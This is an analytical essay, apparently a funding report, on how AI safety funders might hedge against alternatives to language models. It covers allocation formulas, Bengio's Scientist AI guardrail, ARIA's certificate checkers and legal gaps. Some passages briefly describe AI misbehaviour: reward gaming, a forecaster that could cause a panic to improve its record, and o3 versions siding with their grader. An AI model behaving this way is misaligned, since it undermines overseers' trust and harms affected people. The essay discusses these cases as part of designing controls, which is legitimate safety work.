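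The logarithm comes from work on setting research priorities. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. In another essay, Cotton-Barratt finds the same pattern across whole fields. For example, American drug approvals have accumulated at a roughly steady rate while research spending has grown exponentially.

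The pattern may not hold for very young fields, since the essay cites evidence that their returns follow a square root instead. If both terms of the model used square roots, the 22% share would fall to about 5%, because underfunding a field reduces returns much less under a square root than under a logarithm. Returns might even increase at first, since it is hard to do research as the only person in a field. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable.

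The model splits the budget only because the first dollars spent on a neglected problem achieve more than later ones. It includes no reward for spreading risk. An Alignment Forum post compares safety funding to investing and warns against making one big bet. A commenter correctly replied that investors diversify because they will give up some expected return to reduce variance, while safety funders just want the lowest chance of catastrophe.

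### Several alternatives at once

Treating all alternatives as one group can hide the need for a hedge. Of the 30%, about 20 points belong to systems that language-model companies would build or invent, and 10 points to systems from outside laboratories. Suppose half the value of language-model work carries over to the first group and a twentieth to the second. The average transfer rate is then 0.35, which is higher than 0.3, so the model gives a hedge of zero. When the groups are treated separately, existing work already covers the first well, but the second, with p = 0.1 and t = 0.05, should get 5% of the budget.

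Dividing the alternatives further has the opposite effect. If the outsiders' 10% is spread evenly over four unrelated paradigms, each has a 2.5% chance, which is below the transfer rate of 5%, so none should get its own funding. A hedge against outside laboratories therefore makes most sense if the same research would help with several paradigms. Research on reward design is a candidate, because LeCun's planners, a brain-like AGI and agents like Ineffable's all need someone to specify what they should pursue.

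### If the alternative is more dangerous

The model so far treats both outcomes as equally dangerous. A rough research note, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), suggests that the current paradigm might be unusually safe because language models learn about human values from text, unlike a system trained from scratch to win at StarCraft.

Suppose preparing for an alternative does s times as much good as preparing for a language model. Multiplying the second term of the model by s has the same effect as replacing p with

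sp / (1 − p + sp)

With p = 0.2 and s = 3, this comes to 0.6/1.4 = 0.429. If t is 0.3, the alternatives' share rises from zero to (0.429 − 0.3)/0.7 = 18%. A funder can therefore have reason to hedge even if they think an alternative is unlikely and much of today's research will carry over.

However, extra danger justifies extra spending only if research can reduce that danger. If a brain-like AGI were so hard to align that ten times as much work would barely help, s could be less than 1 even though the AGI was more dangerous.

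Timing could also affect s. Forethought estimates that, without an AI takeover, the future would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, partly because a slower transition makes extreme concentrations of power less likely. If alternatives arrive on the later date, that suggests an s of about 1.4. At p = 0.3 and t = 0.3, the share would rise from zero to 11%. But Forethought warns that it could have ranked the two dates the other way if it had made the estimates on a different day.

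### The cost of a wrong guess

Nobody has measured t, so a funder will probably choose the wrong share. The cost of a mistake can be expressed as wasted budget: how much money the funder could lose and still do equally well by splitting the rest perfectly. For p = 0.3, the costs are:

| Share given to alternatives | Waste if t = 0.1 | Waste if t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0 |
| 2.5% | 10% | 0.1% |
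| 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 22% | 0 | 5% |

At this probability, spending too little on alternatives can cost more than spending too much. A 10% share is always close to the best choice in the table, though never the best itself. The argument weakens quickly as p falls. At p = 0.1, a 10% share wastes 3% of the budget if t is 0.1 and 7% if t is 0.3.

### Does neglect settle the question?

About 35 safety researchers work on language models for each one who works on alternatives. In Cotton-Barratt's formula, the value of extra work on a problem is proportional to the chance of facing it, divided by the total work it will receive. If p, the chance of facing the problem with alternatives rather than language models, is 0.3, an extra dollar for alternatives seems to be (0.3/0.7) × 35 = 15 times as valuable as one for language models.

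That calculation counts only the people working on alternatives directly. If it also counts the work that carries over, the dollar for alternatives is worth 2.5 times as much as the other dollar at t = 0.1, and 0.94 times as much at t = 0.3. Counting researchers is therefore a poor way to decide whether alternatives need more money, unless the funder also has a view on how much work carries over.

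### Waiting for a winner

Funders could also keep their money until one of the alternatives proves itself. Toby Ord made the general case for waiting in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He argued that people see distant problems poorly, so they may work on the wrong risk, take the wrong approach to it, or do something that others would have done anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done early is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

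A 2016 essay, later republished on the Alignment Forum, puts a limit on this advantage. A researcher who doesn't know which design will win can always work on the most likely one, so knowing the answer in advance can multiply productivity by at most 1 divided by that design's probability. If the most likely alternative has a 50% chance of winning, waiting at most doubles the value of the work. If it has a 10% chance, waiting could multiply the value by up to ten, which would match Ord's guess.

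Waiting also risks leaving too little time. If early work is worth a fraction d of later work, and w is the chance of a warning that leaves enough time to do the work later, waiting is better when w is greater than d. At d = 0.1, waiting is better if the chance of such a warning is above 10%. For work that would help with several paradigms, d might be 0.5, and the chance would have to be above 50%.

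In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If so, a new paradigm should be visibly useful before it is dangerous, which would give some warning. But they also think AI may greatly speed up research, so the warning could be short. Adapting earlier safety methods to language models took years, so even a clear warning might come too late to do the same for a new paradigm.

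More money does not always shorten research. Ord compares it to building a skyscraper, where each storey must be finished before the next is started. A commenter on *Endgame safety for AGI* thinks alignment is like this, limited by the need for a series of new ideas rather than by computing power. Ord was less sure, because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. Persuading developers also takes time, and Byrnes notes that geologists took decades to accept plate tectonics.

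Language-model research has another claim to priority, which is that its deadline may be sooner. Cotton-Barratt argues that a risk arriving early will receive less work in total, so each hour spent on it counts for more. With estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, his first model made extra work on early AI about three times as valuable as work on later AI, even though they thought early AI much less likely:

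0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

The numbers are the relative likelihood of early AI, how much better people can see what early AI needs, and how many times more work later AI would receive. His second model, which assumes that work done now attracts more workers in future, slightly favours later AI.

The comparison suggests that funders can leave a paradigm expected in the 2040s largely to others. It applies less well to a paradigm that arrives late but becomes dangerous soon after its first success, because most of the extra researchers would have had no reason to study it before that success. A few people working on it now could also train others quickly if it took off. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later.

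Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. A longer timeline makes an alternative to large language models more likely to reach AGI first, but it also gives funders more time to notice its progress.

### Too few people and too little access

Ten per cent of this year's expected safety giving is $185 million, which would pay for 740 researchers at $250,000 each. By one count, that is more researchers than the whole field had last year. Nobody could hire that many to work on alternatives in a year without taking everyone from the language-model teams. Forethought expects that if advanced AI comes soon, the safety field will be short of talent rather than money.

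But the shortage of people affects some kinds of work more than others. A neuroscientist who would never join a language-model team can study social instincts without taking anyone away from that team. The money may also have few better uses while established organisations are short of staff. This makes small grants to unusual people easy to justify, but it doesn't justify a quick move to 10%.

Direct work achieves less when researchers have poor access to the systems. Because t compares language-model work with direct work, halving the value of direct work doubles t. With p = 0.3, the alternatives' share falls from 22% to 12.5% if t rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and to zero if direct work achieves only a third as much. Outsiders can work around the lack of access by experimenting on small agents and published world models, as several research groups did this year, but nobody knows how well the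 results would hold for a much more capable system.

A company might also ignore safety research. If there is only a 50% chance that the developer of an alternative would use it, s is 0.5 and the 22% share falls to 8.5%. Forethought points out that safety researchers have close links with today's leading laboratories and might have much less influence over the companies that replace those laboratories. Funders could build links with Ineffable or AMI Labs while those companies are small, but those links won't help if the danger comes from a company the funders have never heard of.

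### Helping language models in return

Research on alternatives can also help with language models. If a dollar spent on alternatives is worth u dollars of language-model work, the best share for alternatives becomes

(p − t)/(1 − t) + pu/(1 − u)

or zero if that is negative. With p, t and u all at 0.3, the share is 13% instead of nothing.

The history of safety research is better evidence for u than for t. Research on reward-trained agents later proved useful for language models, but nobody has yet had to transfer research in the other direction. The work on reward-trained agents could become more relevant to language models again as developers train them with more reinforcement learning.

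The main reason to expect a lower u in future is that researchers can now study problems such as reward-seeking directly in language models. Small agents are still cheaper and easier to control, so they remain somewhat useful for testing general ideas about how goals form.

### Making the alternatives arrive sooner

Safety research can speed up the technology it studies. An agent that games its reward is hard to sell, so a company might use a better reward design to build a more capable agent. For an example of the cost, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% if a language model comes first and 15% if an alternative does. With p = 0.2, the total risk is

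0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%

If a hedge raises p to 0.21, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the total risk. To break even, it must cut an alternative's risk from 15% to about 14.5%. A good safety programme might cut it much further. But bringing forward a more dangerous alternative does more harm, so a high s is a reason both to hedge and to be careful about what the hedge funds.

Speeding up an approach is less of a worry where companies already have far more money than safety researchers do. It is more of a worry for brain-like AGI, which may be missing an idea rather than money. Byrnes therefore works on the brain's rewards and says as little as possible about how the cortex learns.

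Some people think it would be better for AGI to arrive earlier, because safety researchers could then study real systems. In *Endgame safety for AGI*, Byrnes replies that the final stage will come anyway, and that bringing it forward by several years is like making every safety researcher hibernate for that long. A commenter objected that hardly anyone holds the crude version of the view Byrnes criticizes.

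A more careful version of the argument for hurrying, which Byrnes attributes to Kaj Sotala and Rohin Shah, is that if developers reach AGI sooner, they will have less spare computing power to scale it up suddenly, so people may have more time to react. Byrnes doubts this because he thinks enough computing power for a sudden jump already exists. If he is right, hurrying a brain-like algorithm would leave less time to prepare without making its arrival more gradual.

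### Where researchers and funders stand

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, made one of the clearest early arguments for diversifying across kinds of AI. She listed less popular agent algorithms among the field's neglected assumptions and suggested that someone study the safety of evolution strategies, which improve a system by making random changes and keeping what works. She valued a line of research partly for covering assumptions no one else was exploring. In the model's terms, she emphasised how much the first dollars achieve, but she gave no figure for p or t.

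Krakovna also asked grantmakers to keep diversifying, and mentioned the idea of a lottery among proposals that had passed a quality check. She thought the Future of Life Institute's grants had already helped by bringing in researchers from different backgrounds.

She is also a core contributor to the Google DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues, which makes the opposite choice and concentrates on foundation models trained by gradient descent. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, and language models are the main example. Because powerful AI might arrive by 2030, Shah and colleagues favour protections that developers could quickly add to their current methods. They acknowledge that some other approaches might offer stronger guarantees but doubt they would be ready in time. This amounts to a low p for the next few years and a low value for slow research. The two positions are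 compatible, because a laboratory can specialise in the systems it builds while the field as a whole covers more.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that future systems will be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, which implies a low p and a high t. It also argues that safety methods are unlikely to work on future AI if they show no sign of working on today's models. That is a sensible test for methods meant for language models, but as a general rule it would exclude most work on brain-like AGI, which deals with features that language models lack.

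Byrnes's position implies the largest hedge. He puts the chance that people will eventually build an AGI enough like the brain for his work to be very relevant at well over 50%. Using that figure for p, with t = 0.1, would give alternatives more than 44% of the budget. But p should be the chance that an alternative is the first dangerous AI, which is lower if a language model could become dangerous sooner. Byrnes also says the exact probabilities hardly matter as long as people prepare for every kind of AGI. In the model they do matter, because the best direct share is zero when p is below the transfer rate.

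Coefficient Giving says it hedges across timelines, but no large funder appears to have published a target for spending on alternatives to large language models. Even people who want more variety seldom ask for such a target. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum this year called for "uncorrelated bets", arguing that funders with plenty of money are now more likely to miss good projects than to back bad ones. Its suggestions include citizens' assemblies and mindfulness training for safety researchers, but not research on other kinds of AI.

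## What a hedge could buy

Most practical ways to hedge against an alternative to language models would cost a few million dollars a year. A one-off reserve of $20 million would let safety research grow quickly if one of the alternatives began to work. The most expensive option, building AI that is meant to be safe by design, already has government funding. One of the cheapest is to ask for safety terms before investing in a company or lending it a supercomputer, but no investor appears to have announced such terms.

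| Option | Cost | Who could do it | Value if language models win | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research tied to no paradigm | $5m a year for 20 researchers | Mathematicians and RL theorists | High, if it leads to experiments | Nobody can use the theory |
| Grants for particular alternatives | $6m a year for 24 researchers | RL, robotics and neuroscience researchers | Moderate for reward design, low for brain circuits | The chosen alternative never works |
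| Designs meant to be safer | Tens to hundreds of millions | Non-profits and state research agencies | High, as a check on language-model agents | Companies prefer ordinary agents |
| Access and safety terms | $2m a year for 8 testers | Governments, investors and testing institutes | Some, since the testers could switch | Companies take other money instead |
| A reserve | $20m, once | A funder and an independent tester | The money goes to other safety work | The warning comes too late |

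The costs assume $250,000 a researcher, and the team sizes are only illustrations.

### Research that depends on no paradigm

Some of this work is very cheap. The Corrigibility Research Fund's first round gave eight projects an average of $16,500 each. Paying every rejected applicant the same amount would have cost about $1.5 million. Many of those applications were probably weak, so a funder could support all the good ones for much less.

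The main risk is producing theory that never affects a real system, as happened with much of MIRI's work. Funders could reduce this risk by asking for an early experiment on two kinds of AI, such as a small reinforcement learning agent and an open-weight language model. A result that holds for both is more likely to hold for a third kind than a result tested on only one.

The same approach could produce evidence about the transfer rate, which nobody has measured even though the right size of a hedge depends heavily on it. For $1 million, four researchers could spend a year trying ten published language-model methods on a small agent and an open world model. They would compare the time needed to adapt each method with the time needed to build a substitute from scratch. The results would be a better guide to the research's value than a guess, though they would not measure that value directly.

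### Grants for particular alternatives

The Astera Institute's support for Steven Byrnes is an existing example. His list of open problems gives newcomers somewhere to start, but the work depends too much on one person. Hiring a second and third researcher would probably achieve more than giving him a larger grant.

Three small experiments could start now, each employing two researchers for a year and costing about $500,000 plus computing. One would put a fragile object in a simulated planner's path, one would compare agents trained with and without human text, and one would test Byrnes's Sympathy Reward. The comparison of agents would be useful even if language models prevail over the alternatives, because their developers are also adding more reinforcement learning. The Sympathy Reward test might be useful only for agents like those it uses.

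### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to build a system he calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI that explains what it observes and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals. Bengio and his colleagues want it to speed up science, check what other AI agents are about to do, and help people build more capable systems safely.

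It would learn from human writing without imitating it. Suppose a council writes that a bridge is safe. A language model trained on the letter learns to write similar letters. Scientist AI would record that the council made the claim, and treat the bridge's safety as an unknown. If 90% of such bridges are safe, and councils send reassuring letters about 80% of safe bridges and 60% of unsafe ones, the probability that this one is safe is

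(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 92%

so the letter is weak evidence.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the design. A network called the Predictor estimates the probabilities. An Explainer generates statements that might account for the evidence, such as "nobody has inspected the bridge since 2019", and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. People can read these statements, so they can see at least part of the reasoning behind an answer.

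Developers would train the Predictor only to explain a fixed set of data. They could not reward it for anything that happened after it answered, or choose between versions by their accuracy after release. Without this rule, a system that forecasts bank runs could improve its record by starting a panic.

A separate program would decide whether to release an answer or allow an action. It would compare the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), with and without the action. If the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 without the action and 1 in 100 with it, the log-odds rise from −6.91 to −4.60, an increase of 2.31. A program with a limit of 2 would block the action.

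The safety proof concerns the chance that training produces a Predictor that would cause serious harm even behind this guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Among randomly picked networks with the same training error, some share would be dangerous. R is the largest that share gets at any level of error, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply it. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous network would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers. They expect C to be small because training never rewards an answer for its effects.

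Nobody has measured either number. The inequality follows almost directly from the definition of C, so the safety case depends on the argument that both numbers are small. That argument is the main weakness of the case, because training routinely finds networks that would almost never be picked at random, and a dangerous pattern could arise by accident alongside a useful one. Bengio and colleagues allow for such accidents in C, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says they have proposed experiments to test their assumptions.

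The proof also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, hostile inputs or any agent built on top of the Predictor. It only partly covers beliefs that the network cannot put into words. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but no finished algorithm.

If language models remain the dominant approach, companies could keep their agents and use Scientist AI to check them. Checking one of Ineffable's agents would be harder, because someone would first have to describe its situation and actions in words. Scientist AI is fairly close to a language model, since it learns largely from human writing and reasons in sentences. It is therefore a better hedge against the way companies now train language models than against another paradigm arriving first.

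LawZero started with $30 million and 15 staff, and Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*). By August 2025 it had won a grant from the Gates Foundation and raised more than $35 million in all (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources.

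Canada and Germany promised LawZero much more in September. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) gives the sum as C$300 million, or a little over US$200 million, which will help pay for a Berlin office and computing in Canada. LawZero's own announcement (2026) says "up to" that amount. The full amount is about 16 times the estimated cost of all safety research on alternatives in 2025, though it will presumably last several years.

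If all the money arrives, the two governments will have supplied about six-sevenths of the funding LawZero has announced. LawZero says its non-profit structure insulates it from government pressure, but relying on two governments will test that. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, presented the grant partly as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". In February, the two countries had named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation in a declaration that accompanied a new alliance to reduce their dependence on other countries' technology (Government of Canada, 2026, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*).

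LawZero's main published results are theoretical. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's enthusiastic article *How to keep AI in check?*.

### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI. Engineers write a specification of what must not happen and a world model, which here means a mathematical description of the system they want to protect. An AI then looks for a certificate, which is evidence that a proposed action or controller meets the specification. A small, trusted program checks the certificate.

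For example, one kind of certificate gives every state of a system a danger score of zero or more. The score must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and it must never rise on average from one step to the next. If a water tank starts with a score of 0.02, its chance of ever overflowing is at most 2%. A 5% chance would eventually push the average score to at least 0.05, but the average can't rise above 0.02.

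Finding a suitable set of scores may take an enormous search, but the checker only has to confirm the two conditions. The check doesn't depend on what kind of AI did the search or whether that AI can be trusted. This makes the approach attractive as a hedge, because the same checker could approve the actions of a language model, a reinforcement learning agent or a brain-like system.

The guarantee holds only within the model, so the 2% figure could be badly wrong if the tank's inlet valve can jam and the engineers left that out. LeCun's planners also depend on their predictions, although engineers can inspect a written model more easily than a learned one. The programme has the same difficulty with specifications, because nobody knows how to write "do not manipulate people" as a precise condition. Ammann acknowledges in *Safeguarded AI* that people will need to check the specifications and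 assumptions especially carefully as AI takes over the proofs.

ARIA has already dropped the programme's most ambitious aim. It had wanted to show that AI could be useful while acting only through such a checker, or "gatekeeper", and so build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only this way. Ammann, who directs the programme, now thinks timely international agreement is less likely. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that rapid progress has also disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

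ARIA also moved £18 million, or 31% of the budget, from machine-learning research to software tools. David Dalrymple, who directed the programme at the time, says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants for the machine-learning money. He expected ordinary frontier models to gain the necessary abilities anyway.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and ends in 2027. ARIA highlights one team that interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains work, a very different task from controlling a dangerous AI. The best evidence for the method comes from an earlier American project, where verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. Proofs for large systems have taken far too much effort, and Ammann hopes that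 using many AI agents will change that.

Those agents will mostly be language models, so the programme will be valuable if language models remain dominant. It could also help with an alternative if language models stay reliable enough to do the work. Ammann lists as an open question whether alignment methods will keep working through large advances or "paradigm changes".

Private funders have little reason to match what governments already spend on these two designs. They could do more with small grants that governments have not made, for example by paying an independent team to test LawZero's assumptions about C, or by keeping the best ARIA teams together after 2027.

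### Access and safety terms

Canada and Britain jointly fund alignment research (Government of Canada, 2025), but researchers also need systems to study. The most capable alternatives to large language models will belong to private companies, and a grant to a university does not give researchers access to those companies' agents.

Investors and governments have the most influence before they hand over their money. The British state's two investments in Ineffable probably bought less than 1% of the company, too little to change its policies by voting. The UK government and Sovereign AI mentioned no safety terms in their announcements, and Ineffable's private investors have published none. The contracts are confidential, so they could still contain such terms.

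Supercomputer time gives the state more influence than shares do, because the state can decide whether to renew it. Sovereign AI and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, belong to the same government department. The department could offer computing time only to companies that save copies of their systems throughout training and let the institute experiment on those copies. Højmark and colleagues needed such copies to show that later versions of o3 sided more with their grader.

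Ineffable has raised $1.1 billion, so it could refuse and buy its computing elsewhere. Smaller companies would find free computing harder to turn down. Companies would also find the terms more acceptable if the testers agreed to keep trade secrets confidential and the companies had to do little extra work.

Many developers of language models have made voluntary commitments. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, describing how they would manage risks as their models improved. None of the six companies in the narrow funding total appears to have published one or announced an agreement with an outside testing body. Most are young and may have nothing dangerous to test yet, but they could write a short framework now, stating which results would make them pause and call in outsiders.

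### Which laws would apply

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a safety framework only if they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Developers with less revenue have lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's approach, including the revenue threshold, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

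Money from investors is not revenue, so a laboratory could spend a billion dollars on training without having to publish a framework. It could easily afford to pass the computing threshold. If a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations would cost

$2 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ $139 million

or about an eighth of what Ineffable raised. But a laboratory with a more efficient algorithm might never need that much computing, and then neither state's law would cover its model.

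SB 53 also defines a foundation model partly as one trained on a broad data set. It is unclear whether this definition covers an agent that learned by trial and error in a simulator.

The EU AI Act has no revenue threshold for its rules on general-purpose models. Training a model to the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million on the same assumptions. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach. But the rules apply to models that companies put on the EU market, so a laboratory could develop a dangerous agent privately without triggering them. The Commission's guidelines also identify general-purpose models partly by whether they can generate language, or images or video from text. An agent trained only in simulation might do neither.

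| Law | Little revenue, above the computing threshold | Little revenue, below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Lighter duties | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Lighter duties at most | None |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties once the model is on the EU market | Basic duties at most, unless the Commission designates the model |

Legislators could close part of the gap by counting what a company spends as well as what it earns. The original RAISE Act did so, with a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. Such a threshold would cover a rich laboratory with no customers, but not one that needed very little computing.

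### A reserve with a trigger

Funders may do better to wait for a warning before paying for research tailored to one design, provided they have money ready to spend. A reserve of $20 million would pay 40 researchers for two years. The funder should publish in advance the conditions for releasing the money, so that people do not spend the first months after a breakthrough arguing about whether it counts.

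One sign would be general ability. An independent tester would keep 100 hidden tasks that require no reading, such as unfamiliar games and simulated repair jobs. The funder would release the money if a single alternative system, not tuned for any of the tasks, solved at least 30 of them and at least half as many as the best public language model did. Waiting until the alternative overtook language models would use up much of the warning time.

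Another would be learning without forgetting. A system would learn 20 new tasks in a row, updating its weights as it went. The tester would divide its average final score on those tasks by its average score just after learning each one. A system that averaged 80 at first and 77 at the end would have kept 96% of what it learned. The funder would release the money if a system kept at least 95% and scored at least 80% as well as separate copies trained on one task each.

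The second test should also be open to language models. Most current safety methods rely on fixed weights, so researchers would need to adapt those methods whichever company passed the test first.

A secretive company could pass both tests without telling anyone, which is another reason to negotiate access early. The warning could also leave researchers too little time to adapt existing methods, so funders would need to pay a few specialists now who could train the 40 new researchers. If neither sign had appeared by the end of 2030, the funder could spend the reserve on whatever safety work looked most useful then.
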